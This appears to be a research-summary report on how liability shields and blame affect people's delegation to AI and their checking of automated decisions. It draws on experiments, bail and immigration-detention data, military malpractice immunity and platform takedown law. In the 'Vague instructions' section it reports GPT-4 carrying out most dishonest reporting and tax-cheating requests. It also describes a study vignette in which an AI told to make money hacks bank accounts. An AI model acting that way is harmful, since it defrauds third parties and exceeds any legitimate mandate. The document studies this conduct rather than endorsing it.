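Hüholt and Szech also used the second experiment to test why people delegate. Some participants faced a purely hypothetical version of the choice, in which there was less responsibility to escape. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%). They delegated to a person less often when the donation was real (15.9%) than when it was hypothetical (20.7%), which Hüholt and Szech had not predicted. The researchers conclude that people do delegate to AI to shed responsibility. However,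 people who kept the hypothetical decision never had to make it, so delegating saved effort only when the donation was real. Saving effort could therefore also help explain the rise in delegation to AI, though not the fall in delegation to a person.

They also suspect that people persuade themselves to trust the machine. Participants who could delegate a real decision to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 among those given a hypothetical decision. When the available delegate was a person, the rating was 2.47 whether the decision was real or hypothetical. The experimenters assigned people to these groups at random, so the option to delegate probably did raise the ratings slightly.

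The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest a more innocent explanation, that they expected the AI to decide better. The published percentages imply that about 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to a person. Roughly 13 of those who chose the AI and 12 of those who chose a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility. But 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, and only one said this of a human delegate. Most of the extra delegation to AI could therefore have come from people who thought it was good at the job. However, people who had convinced themselves of this to ease their conscience would have given the same reason.

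Which explanation is right may not matter much for how carefully users check a system. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a user who overrates a system puts too little effort into catching its errors even when fully liable. If having the option to delegate raises people's opinion of the system, then making it available creates some overconfidence.

Nobody could punish the participants in this experiment, and their own pay didn't depend on the choice. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, the participants did have money to gain. Each divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35% did so, and they gave significantly less than the others.

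Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have already meant to be stingy. That explanation is less convincing because generous participants, who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to involve it than selfish ones. ChatGPT only delivered a code, which is hardly a decision, yet involving it still seems to have given participants cover for keeping the money.

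### Vague instructions

A person who delegates also chooses how precisely to instruct the machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this choice in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarizes the results. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine do it.

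| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Trained the machine on data from an honest, partly honest or dishonest player | About half |
| Set the machine's goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People were less honest when their instructions to the machine were vaguer. Telling a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one is plainly lying, but moving a slider towards profit feels more like a business decision. Of the people who cheated by setting a goal, between a third and a half cheated as much as possible. The rest chose a setting between honesty and maximum cheating, which is easier to excuse.

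The table compares using a machine with doing the task oneself, so it can't show whether a vaguely instructed human assistant would have had the same effect. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. There was only "some evidence" that people meant to cheat more when writing for the model. The difference in how the delegates responded was far larger. GPT-4, a 2023 model, carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die task, while human delegates carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the instructor wanted. In a tax version of the task, the figures were 61% and 26%. Newer models may refuse more often, but a firm that replaces a subordinate who might say no with obedient software loses a check on the boss, without anyone having decided to remove it.

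Observers also seem to blame users less for harm done by an AI system when the users' instructions were vague. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user whose AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the system to make money and it had chosen the method, they rated the user's blame at 50. The rating was hardly any lower, at 49, when the system had also chosen the goal.

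That is reasonable if the user couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. A company that sets the same profit target every quarter, and has seen how its software meets it, would have a harder time claiming it couldn't have foreseen the result. The participants had no reason to consider repeated use like this, because they judged a single incident involving a user the story presented as typical.

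### When delegation doesn't help

Other experiments have found no protection from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

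Participants blamed the judge slightly more both when the judge followed the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) and when the judge overruled it (by 6%). Legal scholars had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and that overruling it would increase blame. Whether the advice came from software or a probation officer made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 1,423 new participants, the effects were smaller and no longer significant.

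Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Many seem to have felt that the judge was shirking. Those who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment also blamed the judge more. That view statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm, though Ozer and colleagues warn that the estimate isn't robust. Judges may not know that the public thinks this way, and a field study of bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that they expect a recommendation to protect them.

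Having the option to intervene can also increase blame. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes experiments from the journal *Cognition*. In the first experiment on blame, 136 people in Norway read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and injured two drivers. Some learned that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than those whose version had no manual mode. The pattern also held for robot surgery, X-ray reading and investment advice, and in a further experiment where some participants knew that the AI made fewer errors than people do.

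An owner who only wanted to avoid blame would therefore buy the car without a manual mode and give up any chance of correcting the car's driving. A manufacturer with the same aim would include a manual mode, because it moves blame to the customer whether or not anyone could realistically take over in time. Most buyers aren't thinking about blame, however. In a survey of 97 Americans for the same research, most wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10% more and the car drove much better without it.

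People in charge of a machine don't necessarily feel the responsibility that others assign to them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system could grey out some of those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

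People with only one available action felt much less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the system always left the correct action available. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so less than 2% of the time.

A reviewer whose only real option is to click "approve" is doing nominal review. Such reviewers don't feel responsible, and in this experiment they were right not to, because the system had made the choice. But if the Norwegian results carry over, outsiders will think the reviewer could have stopped the system and will blame them anyway. An organisation could then use a powerless reviewer to take the blame without making its decisions any more carefully.

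### Doctors and mock jurors

Several experiments have used malpractice cases, in which the blame is closer to legal liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every case.

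Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with 1,202 US adults.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
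|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

In 2020, the AI's recommendation gave doctors the same amount of cover for either dose. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points, and the difference for the unusual dose was also 1.22. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68, so the AI's agreement affected scores more than following normal medical practice did. This was still true in 2023, but both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 for the AI's agreement and 0.29 for the standard dose. The reason is unclear, but ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have made people less impressed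 by a computer's opinion.

A doctor doesn't control what the AI recommends and can only decide how to respond. Accepting a recommendation of standard care is clearly safer legally than rejecting it. Accepting an unusual recommendation was slightly safer in 2020, but by 2023 there was no meaningful difference. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would scare doctors away from personalized AI advice, and these results suggest that it wouldn't.

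They are less reassuring about whether doctors will check the advice. Suppose a doctor checks a routine recommendation, decides that it is wrong for this patient and overrules it. If the patient then does badly, the doctor is in the worst position of the four, while one who accepted the recommendation without checking would be in the best. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor must also consider how likely each treatment is to cause harm, since a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong should therefore still overrule it, but one who is only fairly sure has a reason to follow it.

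Medical training doesn't seem to remove this bias. German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was careless, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice about 6 out of 7, regardless of which dose it recommended. Doctors who rejected a standard recommendation got 5.31, and those who rejected an unusual one got 5.79. Only the 5.31 was significantly lower than the score for accepting the same advice.

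Radiology shows the pressure to agree more starkly, because the AI's opinion is on record next to the radiologist's. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults different versions of a story about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Of those who read that an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% of those who read that the AI had caught it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. These figures come from *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company in the field. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something AI has found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all.

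A radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm therefore takes a risk by saying so. Deferring to the AI usually means another test for the patient, and few people sue over an unnecessary scan. The likely result is too many follow-ups and less use of the radiologist's expertise. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a warning that biases like this are "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

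When participants learned that half of the system's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Publishing error rates could therefore protect people who overrule a machine, as well as help them decide when to do it.

In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had wrongly cleared a scan that an AI system had flagged. Radiology Business reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it twice. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses something.

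Liability can evidently reward checking, and immunity would remove that reward. But the second reading in this case did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors still gave credit for the effort. They would presumably give the same credit for a hasty second glance that looked identical in the records, and a hospital mainly worried about lawsuits might settle for that. De Chiara and colleagues found the same problem in their model, where surgeons pay for checks because doing so shifts the blame.

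Ozer's participants, by contrast, were no harder on a judge who overruled the software than on one who followed it. Perhaps people expect judges to use their own judgment but expect radiologists to find whatever is on the scan. If so, results for one profession may not apply well to another, and people could respond differently again to landlords and lenders who use automated scores.

### Changing the legal rule itself

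The participants in these experiments risked a few euros or dollars, a guilty conscience, or nothing. The mock jurors decided whether someone had been careless, but the rules about who pays stayed the same. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied those rules. Its 199 participants, all US adults, each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

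Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third round, participants learned how fault is converted into payments, then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

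In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one case. Where that fault goes when the AI system is removed matters to victims. Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they had to remove the AI system, one added its whole share to the deployer's, bringing it to 55%. Another spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

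When the AI system was removed from the list, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 73% of the judgments that had blamed it. This figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Without them, the victim or user took on more blame at the deployer's expense in 27% of cases. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency between people's first and second answers, because no group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list.

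A deployer might therefore benefit from having people see its system as independent, even though the law doesn't treat it that way. Ozer's participants rated blame for the judge and the algorithm on separate scales, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less. When fault has to add up to 100%, however, the deployer doesn't pay for any share assigned to the victim or the user.

For the third round, the researchers randomly gave a third of participants ordinary rules, under which each defendant pays for its own share of the fault and the victim loses only the part that was the victim's own. The others learned a rule with a sharp threshold:

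| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect the full award from any defendant with some fault |
| Modified joint and several liability | The victim can collect the full award from a defendant with at least 51% of the fault |

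The first two rules work as liability shields for deployers because they cancel a payment the deployer would otherwise owe. Jurors who dislike the result can get around it by adjusting their findings of fact, for instance by finding a careless victim blameless, which would make the shield weaker in court than it looks in the statute.

Few participants did this. Among those who learned one of the threshold rules, 3.9% of judgments crossed the threshold between the second and third rounds, compared with 2.3% in the group with ordinary rules. None of the four rules had a significant effect on its own, but together they made an outcome favorable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

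Some of the individual changes still look deliberate. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised a deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had promised the data would be safe, which the case description didn't mention. None of the participants who crossed a threshold and gave an explanation mentioned the money.

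Nguyen and colleagues argue that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without jurors inventing fault to reach the richer defendant. The results are consistent with that claim but can't exclude a moderate effect. For the 51% rule, the estimated effect was 6.8 points, with an interval extending up to 14.9. The test of contributory negligence was weaker because only 14 of the 58 judgments under that rule started with the victim bearing 1% to 20% of the fault, the range where the researchers expected people to be tempted to cheat.

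The experiment helps predict how much a liability rule would cost a deployer once a case reaches a jury. It did not test how deployers would respond to the rule, since no participant had to decide whether to use an AI system or how carefully to check it.

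## Field evidence on what people do when they are less exposed to blame

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants without money bail. The judges could already see an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk, so the recommendation gave them little new information. But they could point to the recommendation if a defendant they had released committed a crime. Albright (2025) used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to test whether recommendations affect decisions for reasons other than the information they carry.

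### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and added up points for 12 risk factors. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could give the judge the risk level but not the exact score.

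Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not raise $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The 2011 law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been forgoing money bail in only 32%. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at about 4 points instead of 14.

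Albright compares two theories of what the recommendation would do. If it only informs judges about risk, it should have changed nothing, because they already had the risk levels. If it also makes mistakes less costly to the judge, releases should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Only one kind of mistake is visible here. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge looks wrong, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. In the model, a judge requires money bail if

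chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

where misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date, and both costs are to the judge's reputation. With invented numbers, suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay it. The judge loses 10 units of reputation by jailing someone, and 50 if a released defendant misbehaves. The judge will then require money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation absorbs half the blame for misconduct, that threshold rises to 20%, and the judge releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

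Albright first compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The data covered more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, which is the headline increase of 50%.

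The second comparison covered only defendants near the cut-off. Those with 13 points and those with 14 were about equally risky, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. They also got a better risk label and were less likely to have a felony conviction, so there was already a gap between the groups before the law. The gap then grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points, and Albright attributes the 6.2-point increase to the recommendation.

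The law also made it mandatory to discuss the risk level on the call, which had been optional, so it may have given some judges new information. Albright estimated how often judges had already been hearing the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they had heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

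| Defendants | Rate without money bail before the recommendation, or just above the cut-off | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | About 15 points | About 50% |
| Near the cut-off, unadjusted | 16% | 6.2 points | About 40% |
| Near the cut-off, adjusted | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanor charge and no risk factors | 66% | 14–15 points | 22% |

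The adjusted range of 30–40% replaces the 50% that Albright's 2024 draft gave for defendants near the cut-off. It is still less certain than it looks, because it is calculated as if the 80% were known exactly. That figure depends on less than three months of data from before the law, and the 2-point difference behind it was not statistically significant. Under the paper's formula, the bottom of the range would be close to zero if judges had heard the risk level in only about half of the earlier cases.

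The last row of the table is more convincing because it does not depend on that estimate. These defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no pending cases, missed court dates, prior convictions or other risk factors. Judges became considerably more lenient towards them too, even though the label should have made little difference, since a judge could see they were low risk without an algorithm.

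### Whether blame explains it

Albright thinks judges felt safer. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright also cites a report that, after bail reforms in New York City, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

Legal liability can't explain the Kentucky result, however, because US judges are already immune from damages for their judicial decisions. A crime victim could not have sued the judge who released the attacker, with or without a recommendation. The judge might still face bad publicity or lose an election. The study is therefore evidence about reputational exposure and can support claims about liability shields only by analogy.

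Reputation is only one possible reason. Another version of Albright's abstract omits the word "liability" and describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which is closer to what the data can support. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that is burdensome to depart from. In Kentucky, part of that burden was having to give a reason, though a very short one would do. Judges may also have complied out of duty because they took the law as a statement of what elected legislators wanted. The data rule out the theory that recommendations only convey risk information, at least for the most obviously harmless defendants, but can't distinguish between these other motives.

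Elections also test the role of blame, since they increase a judge's exposure to it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a competitive partisan election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. This suggests that judges respond to public scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that they use the algorithm as cover, because detaining a high-risk defendant is the politically safe choice whatever the algorithm recommends.

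Any protection the recommendations gave judges had limits. Adding the increase of about 15 points to the original 31% suggests that Kentucky judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found enormous variation in how closely judges followed such tools, and little or no effect on incarceration. That can be compatible with Albright's results if many of the defendants who avoided money bail could have paid it, because they would have been released either way.

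Albright also did not measure how carefully judges checked the recommendations. The court records contain the judges' decisions but not what they asked on the phone, so a judge who followed the recommendation may have considered the case as carefully as ever. An older study that Albright describes provides some evidence on checking. In 2012, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The errors still affected the sentences judges imposed, which would not have happened if judges had always checked the arithmetic. But nobody's exposure to blame changed in that study, so it does not show that protection from blame caused judges' failure to check.

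### Removing a recommendation to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did the reverse of the Kentucky reform. Its officers use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain people. In June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that release decisions then fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

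An officer who released someone after the change could no longer say that the tool had recommended it, so the blame theory predicts a fall in releases. But Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time as its recommendations, so the officers may have been responding to either.

Politics may also explain part of the fall in releases. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper that uses ICE records from 2013 to 2019, finds that officers began departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, just after Donald Trump took office. It argues that these departures led to the change in the tool, which made official a policy of not releasing people. If so, part of the fall would have happened without the change. Hausman relies on the abruptness of the June change, which makes its effect easier to separate from a gradual trend, but not from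 the effect of any new orders ICE officers received at about the same time.

Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. That gives officers a reason to stop trying to release people against it, even if they don't fear blame. It also shows how an organisation can make a recommendation nearly binding while officers still formally make the decisions. If a firm wants its staff to catch a machine's errors, supervisors' attitude to overrides may matter as much as the law.

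### Doctors with immunity from lawsuits

Kentucky's law and ICE's new tool did not change anyone's right to sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines the effects of legal immunity in the US Military Health System, where patients' right to sue for malpractice depended on who they were and where they were treated.

| Patient | Care at a military hospital | Care at a civilian hospital |
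|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retiree | Could sue | Could sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways other than liability. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that childbirth care off base used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. To account for such differences, Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between military and civilian care for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same difference for family members and retirees, who could sue in both places. This removes any effect of military hospitals that is the same for all their patients. The remaining difference should be the effect of immunity, unless military doctors treat service members differently for some other reason, such as pressure to get them back to work.

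NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes a working paper that used records from 2003 to 2013 to estimate how immunity from lawsuits affected medical spending. The estimated reduction in spending on hospital inpatients was about 5%. The largest change was in diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for patients who could not sue.

How ill patients are may affect which hospital they choose, which could distort the comparison. Frakes and Gruber therefore looked separately at conditions that patients can't easily put off treating, and found that care was still about 2–4% less intensive for patients who could not sue. They also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some active-duty patients into civilian hospitals where they could sue. After a closure, care for active-duty patients living nearby became 3–4% more intensive relative to care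 for other patients.

The effect is in the expected direction, but its size is a little puzzling. A closure moved only about 13 of every 100 active-duty admissions out of military hospitals. If only those patients' care changed, it would have to become roughly a quarter more intensive to raise the average by 3–4%. That is far more than the headline 5%, so the closures may have changed something besides the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive" in the published abstract, which seems about right for the exact figure, although several comparisons show an effect in the same direction.

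NBER's summary reports no evidence that patients with no right to sue did worse on outcomes that included deaths and readmissions, though the results were not conclusive. Only about 1 in 200 of the patients in Frakes and Gruber's data died within 90 days, and fewer than 1 in 100 within a year, so a small increase in deaths would be difficult to detect even in 2.45 million admissions. A missed diagnosis might also take longer than a year to kill someone, or leave them in pain without killing them.

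Still, testing fell by more than a fifth with no visible harm, which suggests that many of the tests were of little value to patients. Doctors had probably been ordering some of them to protect themselves against lawsuits. This is the case from economic theory in which a shield does no damage because the checks it discourages cost more than the errors they catch.

The same may not hold for checks on automated decisions. A military doctor who skips a scan still examines the patient and may see them again the next day if the diagnosis was wrong. Most military doctors are also salaried, as NBER notes, so they may respond to lawsuits differently from doctors who earn more by doing more tests. Active-duty patients are unusually healthy, so a skipped test may matter less for them than for older people. A landlord who stops rereading rejected applications lacks the doctor's training and has little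 chance of finding out about a mistake. Landlords also start out checking much less than doctors do, so the first checks they drop may matter more.

### The study that is missing

The military study provides direct evidence that professionals take fewer precautions when the law protects them from lawsuits. The bail study makes it plausible that a recommendation protects people from blame even when they face no lawsuits, which could lead them to delegate more. But the doctors in the military study were not deciding whether to trust a machine, and the judges in the bail study gained no legal protection. Using the two findings to predict the effects of liability shields for AI requires assuming that people treat protection for relying on a machine much as doctors treat protection for their own decisions, which neither study tests.

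Researchers could test whether liability shields change delegation by studying a legal shield for AI use that took effect on a known date. Suppose one state gives hospitals immunity for errors they make by following an approved diagnostic system, and a neighbouring state does not. Researchers could measure delegation by comparing how often doctors in each state used the system before and after the law took effect. They would need to start measuring well before then, since hospitals might buy the system in anticipation. They would also need to know whether doctors had heard of the immunity and trusted it.

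Checking would be harder to measure. Doctors might overrule the system less often because they had stopped checking its results, or because the developer had improved it. The time they spend on each scan is a better measure, but a doctor can leave a scan open while doing something else. The most direct test would add cases with known errors to the doctors' ordinary work, with safeguards so that no real patient's care depended on them. If doctors caught 60 of every 100 planted errors before the law and 40 afterwards, while the rate in the neighbouring state stayed at 60, the shield would be the likely cause.

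## Online platforms: immunity and automated moderation

Two US laws shield online platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) covers most claims, regardless of how much care the platform takes. Section 512 of the copyright statute (1998) covers damages for users' copyright infringement, but only if the platform removes material when the owner complains. Many companies are covered by both, and automated systems now make a large share of their moderation decisions.

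### How moderation became risky, then safe

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. Under the law for print, a newspaper is liable for a libel it publishes as if it had written it, while a bookseller is liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, as a bookseller. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a newspaper because it had content rules, people who enforced them and software that screened posts for offensive words, so its automated moderation helped make it liable.

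After the ruling, the safest choice for a platform would have been to stop moderating. Congress wanted platforms to moderate, so it responded with two provisions in section 230. Subsection (c)(1), which Reason quotes in full, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a platform that removes material in good faith because it finds the material objectionable. A platform is therefore normally not liable whether it leaves a post up or takes it down. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

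Section 230 did not clearly say whether a platform could be liable for a harmful post once it knew about it. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised T-shirts joking about the attack on America Online and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained and AOL removed the post, but others followed, and soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that section 230 ruled out only the kind of liability a newspaper faces, and that AOL could still be liable as a bookseller would be, for material it knew about. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit disagreed and held that AOL was protected even after Zeran's warnings. The judges reasoned that a service facing liability for every complaint it received could not investigate them all, and would remove whatever anyone complained about.

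A year later Congress adopted liability on notice for copyright, which makes section 512 a rough test of the judges' prediction.

### Removal on notice

The procedure for a host, such as a video site, has four steps:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the allegedly infringing material.
2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
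4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

The host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringement or check the complaints it receives, though Karaganis and Urban note that services may examine a complaint and refuse it if they can tolerate the risk.

| | Section 230 | Section 512 |
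|---|---|---|
| Type of shield | Immunity | Safe harbor |
| After a complaint | Protection continues | Protection ends unless the host removes the material |
| Wrongful removal | Little or no liability | Little or no liability if the host acts in good faith and handles counter-notices |
| Appeal by the user | None required | Counter-notice |

Suppose a video is worth $2 to its host, and someone sends a notice alleging that it infringes copyright. Suppose also that if the complaint is right and the host ignores it, there is a 1% chance that the owner sues and wins $30,000. That is the top of the ordinary range of statutory damages for one work, and wilful infringement can cost $150,000. Leaving the video up then costs the host $300 on average if the complaint is right and nothing if it is wrong. Removing it costs $2, so the host should remove the video unless it is more than 99% sure that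 the complaint is wrong.

Suppose keeping a lawful video is worth $2 to the host, and having someone check a complaint costs $5. The host would not pay for the check even if every complaint were false. If a wrongful removal costs the video's maker $100 and one complaint in ten is false, the check would prevent $10 of harm on average, twice its price, but almost none of that benefit would go to the host. In practice, a host that loses the safe harbor still has ordinary defences to a copyright claim. These reduce its expected liability, but seldom to as little as the cost of a careful review.

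Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which retells a report by 404 Media, describes how a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos used an automated tool to claim musician Samantha Shokin's own recording of a Bulgarian folk song. In October 2026, YouTube's system removed the video, put a strik​e on her channel and rejected two appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, help that few people with a wrongful removal can count on.

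### How accurate automated notices are

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, measured how common such mistakes are. They randomly sampled about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million sent over six months, mostly to Google's web search, which has a similar safe harbor for links. All the sampled requests appeared to be automated. The researchers and a team of law students read each one.

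Nearly 30% of the takedown requests were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the link led to something other than the work named in the complaint, which implies about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. In another 15%, the sender may not have identified the work or the infringing material clearly enough. A questionable request may still be valid, and more than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where infringement is common.

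Google was granting 97.5% of requests at the time. Even if every request it refused was questionable, it must have granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones. This fits the Fourth Circuit's prediction fairly well, though Google refused some requests and partly funded the study.

People also make errors when they send takedown requests. In a separate sample of requests from Google's image search, all sent by people rather than detection software, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of the requests in the sample. Senders risk very little by sending a false notice, whether a person or a program writes it. Urban and colleagues recommend making senders swear that their claims of infringement are accurate, and making it easier for wronged users to recover damages.

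The counter-notice was supposed to catch errors after removal, but the researchers found no counter-notices in either sample. This is only limited evidence that the safeguard fails, because the law doesn't require a search engine to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link. But the companies they interviewed described counter-notices as impractical and rare. A user who sends one risks a lawsuit, and the material stays down for at least ten business days even if the user is right.

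The interviews also show that section 512 doesn't lead every host to automate. Most of the services in the study received few notices and still had people review them. Those that received large numbers of automated notices automated their processing, and some also filtered uploads before anyone complained. All of them had the same safe harbor, so something else must explain the difference, most obviously the number of notices. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which automated sending and automated processing each lead to the other.

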